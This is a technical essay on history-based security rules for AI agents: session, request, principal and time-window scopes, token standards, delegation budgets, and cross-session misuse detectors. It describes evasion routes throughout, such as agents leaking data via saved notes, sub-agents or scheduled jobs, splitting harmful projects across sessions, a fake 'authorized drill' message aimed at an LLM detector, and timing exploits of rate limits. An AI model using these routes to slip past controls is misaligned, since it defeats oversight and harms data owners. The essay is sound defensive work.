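Some security rules treat a new session as a clean start. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of them unless it is supervised by a person or through another reliable check. An agent may swap one property for another during a session, for example by losing external communication before it gains access to internal systems. Meta defines a new session as one that starts with a fresh context window (the text the model can currently read).

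Emptying the context window removes the earlier conversation but not the files, database entries or long-term memory that the agent saved. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that saved files can carry harmful influence into later sessions. A history limited to the new task won't include the events that produced those files.

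In AWS's healthcare example, a rule blocks external calls for the rest of a session once the agent has read a patient's chart. If the agent saves a summary of the chart, a later session can load the summary and send it, because that session's history contains no read of a chart. Rule writers could treat loading saved work as a read of patient data, but then loading any harmless note would also trigger the rule.

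A more precise approach is to keep the history with the data, as Sandhu did with vouchers. *Data Read by Agents* (2026), a developer's account of the source code of Cloudflare OS, describes a version of this for shared workspaces. Each time an agent reads an outside source, the system adds it to a record that stays with the workspace. When a colleague opens the workspace, the system checks whether that person may read every source in the record and refuses access if any check fails. The record is accurate only if each connector reports its reads correctly. The checks cover sharing and opening a workspace, but not everything an agent might send out of it.

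Such labels can make a task's effective history much longer than the task itself. Suppose all of Dana's agents use one notes file, and one of them adds a line about a customer. If the whole file then counts as customer data, every later task that loads it starts restricted. The partner email at step 5 would fail again, even a month later, because the label has no time limit.

Labelling each note separately reduces the problem, but agents often combine notes into summaries, and the system can't rely on the model to track which note each fact came from. So a summary would need the strictest label among the notes the agent had read while writing it. It is often simpler to give a task less information at the start. Dana's message to the partner needs nothing from the customer notes, so the dispatcher can start T3 without them.

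## History that follows the originating request

Under request scope, a rule counts every action that descends from one instruction, no matter how many tasks, sub-agents and services carry out the work. An agent that has read a customer record can't get around rule N by asking a sub-agent to send the email, because both actions descend from the same instruction.

To apply this scope, the system has to know where each piece of work came from. Whenever one task, agent or call starts another, the system records the first as the parent of the second. The originating request of any piece of work *x* is then

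root(*x*) = root(parent of *x*), or *x* itself if it has no parent

and the history for a proposed call *a* is every event *e* with root(*e*) = root(*a*). This works only if every component that starts work records the parent. If one fails to, the new work counts as a new request and begins with an empty history.

### One identifier from Dana to the payment service

The simplest way to keep track is to give each originating request an identifier and send it along with all the work that follows. AWS's agent product can do this with its session identifier, provided that the application generates a new one for each instruction. For a refund under Q1, AWS describes a chain like this:

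1. Dana's application generates an identifier for Q1 and sends it to the gateway with her login credential.
2. The gateway creates a Workload Access Token, which AWS's identity service signs. The token contains the identifier, Dana's identity as the original caller, and an ordered list of the AWS services that the request has passed through.
3. The gateway sends the request and the token to Runtime, the AWS service that runs the agent.
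4. When the agent calls the refund tool, Runtime exchanges the token for a new one with the same identifier and caller and a longer list of services.
5. The gateway that receives the call checks it against the history for that identifier and caller. If the rules allow the refund, the gateway passes the call to the payment service.

The agent's code doesn't handle the identifier and can't decode or alter the token. A planted instruction therefore can't easily make the agent present a call as part of a different request.

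The token expires after 15 minutes and T2 starts hours after T1, so the token can't connect them. Whatever starts T2 must send Q1's identifier to the gateway again under Dana's identity, because AWS keeps a separate history for each combination of identifier and caller. If a scheduling service sends Q1's identifier but uses its own identity, T2 will presumably start with an empty history. AWS's documentation doesn't specify what happens when an agent works for more than 15 minutes before its next tool call, so anyone with slow agents should test this.

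### When a component drops the token

Suppose the company runs its own routing service between the agent and the gateway, and the service doesn't forward the token. The result depends on what it sends instead:

| What the routing service sends | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No identifier | The request fails if the gateway's policy engine has a temporal policy |
| A new identifier | A new, empty history |
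| Q1's identifier, under the routing service's own login | A separate history without Dana's earlier actions |

AWS documents the first result, and the other two follow from how AWS matches sessions to callers. The first failure is the safest, because in the other two cases work continues normally and rule N allows the leak. A company can test for this problem by reading a dummy customer record and then trying to email it through every route its agents use.

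Temporal policies work only within one AWS account and region, so a refund in the support department's account won't count toward a cap in the finance department's account.

### Token exchange records who acted

Companies that don't use AWS's product can build on OAuth, the most common standard for giving one program limited access to another. An extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, lets a service trade one token for another when it passes work on. The new token can list everyone who has acted so far:

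```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "complaint-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here the refund agent is acting for Dana, and the complaint agent acted before it. The list doesn't include what either agent did, so a decision point can't use it to determine whether anyone has read a customer record. The list also doesn't identify the request, so if Q1 and Q2 pass through the same two agents, their lists are identical.

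The standard also prohibits services from basing access decisions on any actor in the list except the current one. Earlier actors are "informational only" (Jones et al.). A company that wanted to deny refunds whenever a web-browsing agent had taken part would need rules beyond the standard.

Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana cancels Q1 and the company revokes the complaint agent's token, the refund agent's token may remain valid until it expires.

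Two proposals would make the list of actors more reliable, though it still wouldn't record what each actor did. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines ways to preserve and validate the list across exchanges. *OAuth Actor Receipts* would add signed evidence from earlier steps, so a service wouldn't have to trust that the latest token issuer had kept the list intact.

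### Transaction tokens identify the request

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, comes closer. It describes a signed token that contains a unique transaction identifier, the principal, the purpose of the request and details that must not change, such as the amount of a trade. One token service issues all the tokens within a trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls. Every service that receives a token must pass it on unmodified, so the last service gets the same identifier as the first.

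The draft isn't a standard yet. Its latest revision, number 11, is dated 30 July 2026. According to the IETF's page for the draft, it has working-group consensus and is awaiting a write-up, with submission to the steering group planned for December 2026.

A transaction token contains no history, but a decision point could use its identifier to look up the history. However, these tokens should last only minutes, and the one in the draft's example lasts six. The token service may replace a token with another that has the same identifier only while the original is valid. After it expires, any newly issued token gets a new identifier. If Dana's agent pauses for an hour, the company therefore needs its own record that the new transaction continues the old request.

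An optional protection against stolen tokens could also cause false blocks. Under the draft, a service may reject a transaction identifier it has already received. A payment service that did so would reject the second refund under Q1, even if the refund cap allowed it.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the current agent, the agent that started the chain and a count of the agents involved to the token, but it still doesn't record what the agents have done. Each agent should get a replacement token before it calls the next service, or this information becomes out of date. The proposal also bars the token service from relying on an agent's own reports for anything that affects authorization. It is an individual draft that no working group has adopted.

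### What a sub-agent inherits in APC

In APC, sub-agents share their session's history, so when a sub-agent sends an email, the system checks it against what the agent that started it has read. When one agent delegates to another, only the permissions both agents have remain, and the prohibited pairs of both apply, as described earlier. Muruaga adds a budget with six ceilings: the depth of delegation, total "blast radius", irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains and computing cost. Ceilings can only stay the same or fall with each delegation, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's budget.

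Blast radius measures how much damage access to a resource could do. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo and how sensitive the data is. An agent may use a permitted resource *r* only if

score(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already spent

By default, each delegation multiplies this ceiling by 0.7. Suppose the main agent has a ceiling of 2 and reads a customer record, which counts as 0.72 under Muruaga's illustrative scores. It then starts a sub-agent, which immediately starts another.

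| Agent | Ceiling | Spent | Left | Outside email (0.78) | Shared document (0.40) | Calendar entry (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 2.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sub-agent | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Second sub-agent | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 | Deny | Deny | Allow |

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. Its permissions are a subset of the parent's, its spending ceiling is no higher, and its spending is no lower, so it has no more left to spend than the parent. His implementation gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight steps. He wrote the scenarios himself, so the results mainly show that the code follows the model.

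The table also shows how the default can cause false blocks. Under this budget alone, the main agent may send an outside email but its sub-agent may not send the same one. An agent that divides its work among specialists therefore gets less done than one that does everything itself. The 0.7 factor is optional, and the theorem still holds if the ceiling stays the same at each step.

### Two sub-agents with one allowance

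The theorem compares each agent with its ancestors, not with other sub-agents of the same parent. This matters for spending limits. APC's six ceilings don't include money, but suppose the company adds a $5,000 refund cap per originating request. The main agent refunds $2,000 and starts sub-agents A and B at the same time. Each inherits the $2,000 already spent and asks to refund another $2,500.

| Event | Separate copies of the total | One shared counter |
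|---|---|---|
| Start | A: $2,000; B: $2,000 | $2,000 |
| A requests $2,500 | A: $4,500, allow | $4,500, allow |
| B requests $2,500 | B: $4,500, allow | Would be $7,000, deny |
| Money actually refunded | $7,000 | $4,500 |

With separate copies, neither sub-agent exceeds the limit according to its own record, yet together they break it. If the cap is *L*, the parent has spent *s* and it starts *n* sub-agents with separate copies, total spending can reach

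*s* + *n*(*L* − *s*)

The maximum is $8,000 with two sub-agents and $32,000 with ten. Lowering the ceiling helps only when there are few sub-agents. If the company applied APC's 0.7 factor to money, each sub-agent would have a ceiling of $3,500 and could refund another $1,500. Two sub-agents could bring the total to exactly $5,000, but a third could bring it to $6,500.

A shared counter prevents this overspending for any number of sub-agents, provided that the check and the update happen in one atomic operation. Muruaga requires budget updates to be atomic and checks for prohibited combinations to run one at a time, but his inheritance rule doesn't specify whether sub-agents of the same parent share one total. If each sub-agent had its own copy of the total, atomic updates wouldn't prevent the overspending.

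Separate copies can fail even when the sub-agents work one after the other. Suppose A refunds $3,000 and finishes, but the main agent's total stays at $2,000. The main agent then starts B, which inherits the $2,000 total and can refund another $3,000. Inheritance only passes an agent's total to the sub-agents it starts, so the system also needs a way to add their spending to that agent's total.

For the same reason, a token should contain the request's identifier and not its remaining allowance. Two services can safely hold copies of the identifier, but copies of the allowance would be out of date as soon as either service spent money.

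### Work that starts without a person

A nightly job starts without a human instruction. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets a service request a transaction token for a scheduled task, either in its own name or on behalf of a user. If each run is a new request, it starts with an empty history. That is usually reasonable for a job that an administrator set up, because if history carried over between runs, one read of customer data would restrict every later run.

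Treating each run of a scheduled job as a new request isn't safe when an agent set up the job. An agent that has read a customer record could schedule an email for five minutes later and escape rule N. The call that creates the job belongs to request Q1, so the system should record Q1 as the origin of every run.

The same applies when one action triggers another. For example, a completed refund may put a message in a queue, and a second agent may later read it and write to the customer. By then, the transaction token may have expired. A trusted component should therefore store Q1's identifier in the queued message, so the token service can add it to the new token. Rules can then match on the originating request even though the transaction identifier has changed.

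Messages from outsiders are harder to connect to an originating request. If a customer replies about the complaint, the system could use the complaint number to connect the reply to Q1. This is fairly safe for forbid rules, since the extra history can only restrict the new work. But if Q1's approvals also carried over, anyone who knew the number could use them. The system should therefore apply Q1's restrictions to work that the reply starts but require new approvals.

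### Paused, merged and repeated requests

Suppose an agent pauses on Monday to wait for a customer's documents and resumes on Thursday. In AWS's product, a session expires after 24 hours without activity, and the first request with an identifier creates a session. Reusing Monday's identifier on Thursday would presumably start an empty history, even though the agent may have saved the customer record with its unfinished work. A company that builds its own system should keep the identifier and the history at least as long as that saved work.

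Sometimes an agent combines two requests into one task. Suppose two complaints concern the same faulty product, each request has a $5,000 cap, and refunds so far total $4,000 under the first and $3,000 under the second. If the system merges the histories, the $7,000 total exceeds the cap and the agent can't refund anything more. It is better to check a new $1,000 refund against each cap separately. The refund would bring the totals to $5,000 and $4,000, which are within both caps.

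For rule N, by contrast, a read of a customer record under either request should count, because the task may use data from both. An approval should count only for the request that the manager approved. The system therefore has to store all of the task's originating requests, but neither AWS's token nor a transaction token is designed to identify more than one.

The most difficult case is when a user asks again after a denial, for example when Rule B denies a refund and Dana types "try again". If the application treats each message as a new request, the total resets to zero and the refund goes through. If it treats the whole conversation as one request, a customer record that the agent read in the morning blocks an unrelated email in the afternoon. A reasonable default is to treat follow-up messages as part of the earlier request until Dana starts a new one with a button outside the chat,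 which the agent shouldn't be able to press.

Broad instructions cause a similar problem. If Dana asks an agent to "handle this week's complaints", one request may cover 100 customers, and reading the first record blocks every outside email for the rest of the week. The dispatcher could treat each complaint as its own request, but an agent could then read a record for one complaint and leak it while working on another.

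### Ways around request scope

Request scope stops an agent from escaping a rule by delegating work, dividing it into tasks or running sub-agents in parallel, as long as each step preserves the identifier and the shared totals. It doesn't stop data from moving between requests. One agent could save a customer record in shared notes under Q1, and another could load the notes and email the record under Q2. The classified inputs in Silverlock's model would help here.

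Histories that follow the originating request wouldn't help with spending limits, because starting new requests evades a limit as easily as starting new tasks does under task scope. Ten requests with a $5,000 cap each can pay out $50,000.

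## History kept for a principal

A rule with principal scope counts every action one principal takes, or agents take in that principal's name. Starting a new request doesn't evade the rule, so ten requests from Dana would share one $5,000 refund cap. The best-known rule of this kind is older than AI agents and has no time limit.

### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes a rule for financial firms that advise competing companies. An analyst who has seen one bank's confidential plans must not advise a rival bank.

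In the model, each file concerns one company, and companies that compete with each other form a conflict-of-interest class, such as banks or oil companies. The system records which files each person has opened. A person may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* they have ever opened,

class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*) or company(*c*) = company(*r*)

So a new file must concern either a company the person has already worked on or a company in a different class from all of those. Suppose a new analyst, Maya, asks for these files:

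| Day | File | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank A's merger plan | Allow | She has opened nothing yet |
| 2 | An oil company's forecast | Allow | Different class |
| 3 | Bank A's accounts | Allow | Same company as on day 1 |
| 4 | Bank B's accounts | Deny | Bank A's competitor |
| 1,000 | Bank B's accounts | Deny | Bank A's competitor |

If Maya had opened Bank B's file first, she would have lost access to Bank A instead. The rule makes access to the banks mutually exclusive but lets her choose the first one. Entries in the model's record are permanent, so once she reads one bank's file, she can never read another's.

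Brewer and Nash's second rule lets a person write to a company's file only if that person has read no confidential data about any other company. Without this rule, Maya could copy Bank A's figures into the oil company's file, where a colleague who advises Bank B and the same oil company could read them, even though neither of them had opened both banks' files. Data that no longer reveals which company it describes is exempt, so analysts can still compare a client with its industry. Brewer and Nash offered a proof that their rules work, but *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports that Lin found a major flaw in the proof the same year.

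The write rule blocks far too much, as Sandhu (1992) showed in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. Once Maya has read files from two clients, she can't save anything anywhere. Sandhu's solution is to distinguish a person from the programs that run for that person. Maya's record keeps growing, but each session she starts has a fixed label. In a session labelled "Bank A", programs can read and write Bank A's files but can't open the oil company's. In another session she can work for the oil company, but she can't open Bank B's files in either session.

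Sandhu wanted to stop malicious programs that run with an honest user's rights, rather than dishonest users, because no computer system can stop a consultant from leaking information by phone. A prompt-injected agent poses much the same problem as a malicious program. Applied to agents, his design would keep the long-term history with the person and confine each run of an agent to one client.

### Why a permanent rule suits analysts better than agent services

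A permanent rule makes sense for Maya because she can't unlearn Bank A's plans. The record also has legal value because, as Brewer and Nash noted, a firm in some countries could defend itself against charges of insider dealing by showing that it had enforced the policy.

Brewer and Nash proved that this rule requires a firm to have at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so a firm with five banks as clients needs at least five analysts. Five may still be too few, because if all of them open the same oil company's files, none of them can advise its competitor.

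Suppose the firm has one agent service for all its staff and treats the service as the principal. After the first job for Bank A, no one could use the service for any other bank. Under Rule N, once the service had read one customer record, it could never again email an outsider for anyone. The block on Dana's partner email at step 5 would be one of many false blocks.

The reason for a permanent rule is also weaker here because, unlike Maya, an agent can start a job for Bank B with no memory or files from Bank A.

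Staffing is easier with software, because the firm could create five agent identities, one for each bank, and give each its own files and memory. But if identities are that easy to create, an attacker or a careless developer can also get a clean history by creating a new one. Brewer and Nash foresaw a version of this problem and insisted on tying the history to the human being, not to a combination of user and program. Otherwise, a user could open two banks' files through two different programs.

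AWS's temporal policies can't express a lasting Chinese Wall, since their windows end after 24 hours. A firm using them would have to keep a permanent record elsewhere and supply the result with each request.

### Choosing whose history to keep

When Dana's agent issues a refund, the refund becomes part of Dana's history, the agent's and her company's. A history-based rule has to specify which of these histories it checks.

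| Key | What the rule catches | Whom it wrongly blocks | How work slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human user | Combinations across all of one person's agents and requests | The same person, on unrelated work | A colleague's agent takes the second step, or the person has a second account |
| Agent instance (one running copy) | Combinations within that copy, whoever asked | The next person the copy serves | Another copy takes the second step |
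| Agent service (all copies) | Combinations across copies and users | Users who had no part in the first step | Another service takes the second step |
| Shared credential | Combinations across everything that logs in with it | Unrelated users and programs behind the same login | Someone uses a second credential |
| Customer organization | Combinations that colleagues split between them | Colleagues on unrelated work | A contractor or a separate subsidiary takes the second step |

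A human key is the natural choice for conflicts of interest and personal spending limits, but it works only if each person has exactly one identity. Sandhu assumes this and admits that only good administration can ensure it. A human key also misses cooperation between colleagues. If Dana's agent reads a customer record and saves it in a shared folder, her colleague Lee's agent can email it to an outsider without breaking rule N.

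A key for the whole organization would catch this leak but would make rule N useless in practice. In any sizable company, somebody has read a customer record recently, so nobody could email a supplier. The same key works well for a running total when it doesn't matter who spends the money, as with a cap on everything the company pays one supplier.

An agent-instance key causes few false blocks if each copy of the agent does one job, but an attacker can evade it by starting more copies. An agent-service key suits limits on the whole service, such as a cap on the total refunds a newly installed complaint agent can issue, regardless of who asks for them.

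Identities also change. Sandhu advises that a user who has already seen confidential data in another system should start with a record showing that they have seen it. The same precaution makes sense when a company moves an agent's saved memory to a new service.

### Shared credentials and a gateway without logins

Many applications log in to their tools with one credential for all their users. The decision point then can't distinguish Dana's calls from Lee's unless each request also identifies the user.

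AWS describes a company that hosts agents for many users behind one application credential. Each request carries a token with a claim naming the user, and the gateway uses that claim to keep users' histories separate. A limit of $100 in tool calls per session therefore applies to each user separately. If the token named only the application, the gateway would presumably treat all users as one caller. Their histories would then stay separate only if the application gave each user a different session identifier.

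On a gateway that doesn't authenticate callers, everyone who sends the same session identifier shares one history. The effect depends on the rule:

- Under a limit of three transfers, one caller can use up all three and block everyone else.
- Under a rule that requires tests before a software release, one caller can run the tests and another can release something else.
- Under rule N, one caller's read blocks another caller's email, but anyone who wants to avoid the rule can send a new identifier.

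Of these, the release is the most dangerous, because one stranger's action gives another stranger permission. AWS says such a gateway can still enforce a collective limit, such as 100 calls to a tool per session.

### One agent that serves several people

When an agent works for several people at once, verifying each user's login isn't enough to determine what the agent may do. Silverlock gives the example of an agent in a workspace shared by Alice, who is allowed to see revenue data, and Bob, who isn't. The agent summarizes a discussion for Alice using a source that only she can open, and then Bob asks it a question. If the answer draws on Alice's source, the agent has leaked the data. The same leak occurs if the system saves an answer prepared with Alice's permissions and later shows it to Bob.

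One solution is to give each user a separate context, memory and record of tool calls, so that one user's actions can't affect another's. The research system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) does this. Rule N then works as it would with two agents, and Alice's reads don't restrict Bob. But the agent can't use what it learned from one of them to help the other, so they lose much of the benefit of sharing it.

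Separating the histories without also separating the context windows would be less safe than keeping one shared history. Suppose the agent reads a customer record on Alice's behalf, and the record stays in a context window that Bob's requests also use. Bob then asks the agent to email a supplier. Rule N allows the email because Bob's history contains no read, even though the record is still in the model's context.

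The other solution is a common grant, under which the agent may do only what everyone in the group may do:

common grant = Alice's permissions ∩ Bob's permissions

Suppose Alice may read revenue data and support tickets, while Bob may read support tickets and personnel files. The agent may then read only support tickets. Each new member can further reduce what the agent may read, and one intern in a channel could make the agent nearly useless to the managers there.

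A common grant prevents the agent from showing people data they aren't allowed to see, but it doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. Alice and Bob may both have permission to read customer records and to email outsiders, so the group still needs rule N. As with two merged requests, a read for either person should count against both, but an approval for Alice shouldn't count for Bob.

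*Harness-MU* (2026) describes a compromise in which each user has a private context and all authorized participants can see a shared space. This would let Alice and Bob work together on support tickets without exposing Alice's revenue data. Some component still has to decide what may move from a private context into the shared space.

Leaving that decision to the model is risky. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in several multi-user situations. In one, the model guarded a salary database that an HR director could consult but an engineer could not. Some users falsely claimed to have permission, and privacy violations increased as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues point out that models learn from conversations with a single user. The interfaces they tested also put everyone's messages under one user role, with names attached.

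According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Mireshghallah and colleagues found privacy leaks in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, even when the prompt contained explicit privacy instructions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks to a pooled memory, where a search for one user returned another user's entries.

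Silverlock suggests labelling every retrieved item, tool result and saved answer with the permissions under which the agent obtained it. The system would compare the labels with the current user's permissions before data enters the context and again before an answer leaves it. The difficulty is that the model may lose the labels between these checks, when it combines sources. Silverlock considers the problem open and knows of no widely deployed system that solves all of it.

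### Magnet

An organization can also use a principal's history to look for misuse that no exact rule describes. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studied attackers who divide a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and give each task to a fresh agent. The study tested nine models on two projects, one involving online fraud and the other a physical weapon. An attack counted as a success if the combined results met at least half of the criteria for the finished project.

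Across 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything in one message, 26% when the request was spread over several messages in one session, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Fewer of the failures in separate sessions were refusals, which fits the explanation that models can't recognize a harmful project when they see only one piece of it. However, two of the models were no more vulnerable to divided attacks.

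Magnet tries to detect such projects by collecting the pieces under one user ID:

1. Experts divide each kind of attack into the capabilities it requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and marks which of those capabilities the agent has provided. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to fake.
3. The system combines the marks from all the user's sessions. A capability counts as present if any session provided it.
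4. The system flags the user if the total covers a chosen share of the capabilities for any one attack.

Suppose an attack needs five capabilities. One session provides the first and fourth, and another provides the second and fourth. The user now has three of the five, so Magnet flags the user if the threshold is one half. The repeated fourth capability counts only once, and harmless sessions don't lower the total.

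Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. One judged each session alone, and the other judged the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
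| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

The paper's text doesn't include Magnet's precision, but readers can calculate it from Magnet's recall and its F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and recall. Magnet is only slightly better than the 20-message detector, so most of the gain comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's advantage is larger when an attacker floods the history with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

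Whether Magnet is precise enough for automatic blocking depends on how common attackers are. Its 95% precision comes from a test set that Isak and Dressman describe as balanced. If half of the cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless ones, or 3.6%. Suppose Magnet had the same error rates on a service with 100,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. It would flag 75 attackers and about 3,600 innocent people, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

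Long histories could make this worse. Magnet never removes a capability from a user's total, and a web developer may over the years legitimately collect several components of an online fraud. In the experiments, adding harmless sessions to attackers' histories changed detection little, but the experiments didn't measure how often innocent users reach the threshold as their histories grow.

The choice of key also limits Magnet. An attacker with several accounts can divide the project among them, a case Isak and Dressman left for later work. They suggest keys that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, device fingerprints or network addresses. But those keys can group unrelated people, such as everyone on the same office network.

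### The cross-session threat benchmark

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* reports false alarms separately for ordinary work and for harmless work that resembles an attack. The second kind includes a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each of the benchmark's two sets has 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks.

In the first set, a judge that reads one session at a time can detect every attack. For the second set, another model repeatedly rewrote the suspicious sessions to get them past that judge, while keeping the details that connect the sessions. The harmless cases stayed the same.

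All three detectors in the table used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gave it different parts of the history.

| What the model reads | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, second set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
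| Up to 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did better with 50 selected entries than with the full log, although every log fitted into its context window. A model judging a long record can miss what matters in it, whereas a forbid rule such as rule N still detects a read of a customer record however many other events are in the log.

There are too few cases for precise comparisons, since one false alarm changes a rate by 7 percentage points. The cases are also synthetic, and the paper warns against using the scores to predict error rates in real traffic. For the detector with 50 entries, a success means the model identified the right attack from the selected record, but not necessarily before the damage.

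### Suspicion is not a decision

Rule N denies an email because the record contains a particular event. Anyone can check that event, and the same history always gives the same answer. Magnet and the benchmark's detectors estimate whether a pattern of behaviour looks like an attack. They can find combinations that nobody wrote an exact rule for, but some of their answers will be wrong.

Attackers can also try to influence a detector that uses a language model. In some of the benchmark's cases, the attacker finishes the attack and then adds a message claiming it was an authorized drill and asking the reader to withdraw the alert. If the detector does so, the benchmark counts the attack as missed. Such a message can't remove an event from the history that rule N uses.

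Errors are especially harmful with principal scope because a flag affects all of a person's later work. A company could instead record the flag as an event and write an exact rule about it. For example, after a flag on Dana's account, her agents could email outsiders only once a reviewer had cleared the flag. The detector would still make mistakes, but a mistake would block Dana's access only until the review, rather than permanently.

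## History limited to a rolling time window

Under a rolling window, an event stops counting once it reaches a certain age. A rule that uses Dana's whole history as a principal may block her because of something an agent did last year. A 24-hour window removes that problem, but anyone who wants to evade the rule can wait a day and try again.

A time window still needs a key that determines whose events count. AWS's example of "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account. A good key for a limit is costly to replace. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that websites use to encrypt traffic, launched without asking for contact information or verifying email addresses. It therefore limited the number of certificates per week for each registered domain, because domains cost money (Let's Encrypt, 2025). An attacker can still evade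 the limit by buying more domains, but has to pay for each one.

### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window starts and ends at set times, such as midnight. With a fixed daily cap of $5,000, an agent can refund $5,000 at 23:55 and another $5,000 at 00:05 without breaking the rule, because the total resets to zero at midnight. At 00:05, a rolling 24-hour window still includes the first refund, so the system denies the second one and keeps denying it until 23:55 that evening.

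If the cap is *L* and the window's length is *w*, a fixed window can let up to 2*L* through in a period no longer than *w*, while a rolling window never lets through more than *L*.

Fixed windows have some advantages. The system stores only one total, users know when their allowance resets, and the periods match the budgets most companies already use. Fixed windows also cause fewer denials. Dana's $2,000 refund at step 6 would pass under a calendar-day cap, because Monday's refunds stop counting at midnight. However, the company has to choose a time zone, and days when the clocks change last 23 or 25 hours.

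AWS's temporal policies support only rolling windows. AWS says that rules that reset on a calendar boundary need a different control, and InfoQ reports that windows tied to clock times are planned for Dogwood.

### How to keep a rolling sum

The system keeps a list of the refunds in the window, oldest first, and their total *S*. When an agent requests a refund of *x* at time *T*, the system does the following:

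1. It removes every entry from before *T* − *w* and subtracts its amount from *S*.
2. If *S* + *x* > *L*, it denies the refund.
3. Otherwise it adds the time and amount to the end of the list, adds *x* to *S* and allows the refund.

With a $5,000 cap on Dana's last 24 hours, her agents' refunds would go as follows if one of them tried step 6 again an hour later:

| Request for $2,000 | Entries removed | *S* before | Answer | *S* after |
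|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:05 | None | $0 | Allow | $2,000 |
| Monday 15:10 | None | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 |
| Tuesday 09:05 | None | $4,000 | Deny | $4,000 |
| Tuesday 10:10 | Monday 10:05 | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 |

The list also shows when a denied refund would fit within the limit, so the system can tell Dana to try again after 10:05. The three steps have to run as one operation. Otherwise, parallel requests can be approved using an outdated total, which *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls stale authorization.

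The algorithm needs little time or memory for refunds. It adds and removes each entry only once, and if a time and an amount take 16 bytes, 1,000 refunds a day take 16 kilobytes. Limits on web requests or messages may involve millions of events, and the list then takes far more memory. No exact method can avoid this growth entirely. Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows*, proved that an exact count over the last *W* items of a stream, where each item either counts or doesn't, needs at least *W* bits of memory. Storing only the total isn't enough, because two histories with the same total today can have different totals tomorrow, depending on when their events leave the window.

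### Approximating the sum with buckets

A system can save memory by dividing time into buckets and storing one refund total for each. With hourly buckets, a 24-hour window needs 25 totals because it usually begins partway through one bucket and ends partway through another. The number of totals stays the same however many refunds there are.

The error comes from the oldest bucket, because its total doesn't show which refunds are still inside the window. If the system counts that bucket in full, some refunds count for up to an hour too long. This may block refunds that should be allowed, but the agent can't exceed the cap. If the system ignores the bucket, refunds drop out up to an hour too early, and the agent can overspend by as much as the whole cap. For example, it could refund $5,000 at 10:59 on Monday and another $5,000 at 10:01 on Tuesday. A system that enforces a spending cap should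 therefore count the oldest bucket in full. Shorter buckets reduce the error and need little extra storage. With five-minute buckets, the system stores 289 totals, and a refund counts for at most five minutes too long.

Cloudflare went further and kept only two counters, as described by Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. Its method assumes that requests in the previous period came at a steady rate. Suppose that 15 seconds into the current minute a client has made 18 requests, after 42 in the minute before. Three quarters of the previous minute is still inside the window, so the estimate is

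42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

and a limit of 50 is almost reached. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests. Three sources got through above their limit, all by less than 15%.

That is accurate enough for web traffic, but those sources weren't timing their requests to exploit the estimate. Suppose a company used the same method for a $5,000 daily cap, and an agent refunds $5,000 at 23:59 on Monday. The method would block another $5,000 refund just after midnight. But by 23:58 on Tuesday it gives Monday's total a weight of only 2 minutes in 1,440, or about $7, so the agent can refund another $4,993. It has then paid out almost $10,000 in less than 24 hours.

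Ben Basat and colleagues approximate the count with a guaranteed maximum error. Their algorithm stores one bit for each block of the stream and carries any remainder over to the next block, so errors don't build up. Allowing an error of five in either direction reduces the memory needed by almost 90% compared with an exact count. An error of five hardly matters for a limit of 10,000 messages, but it would make a limit of three transfers meaningless.

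### $4,999 a day

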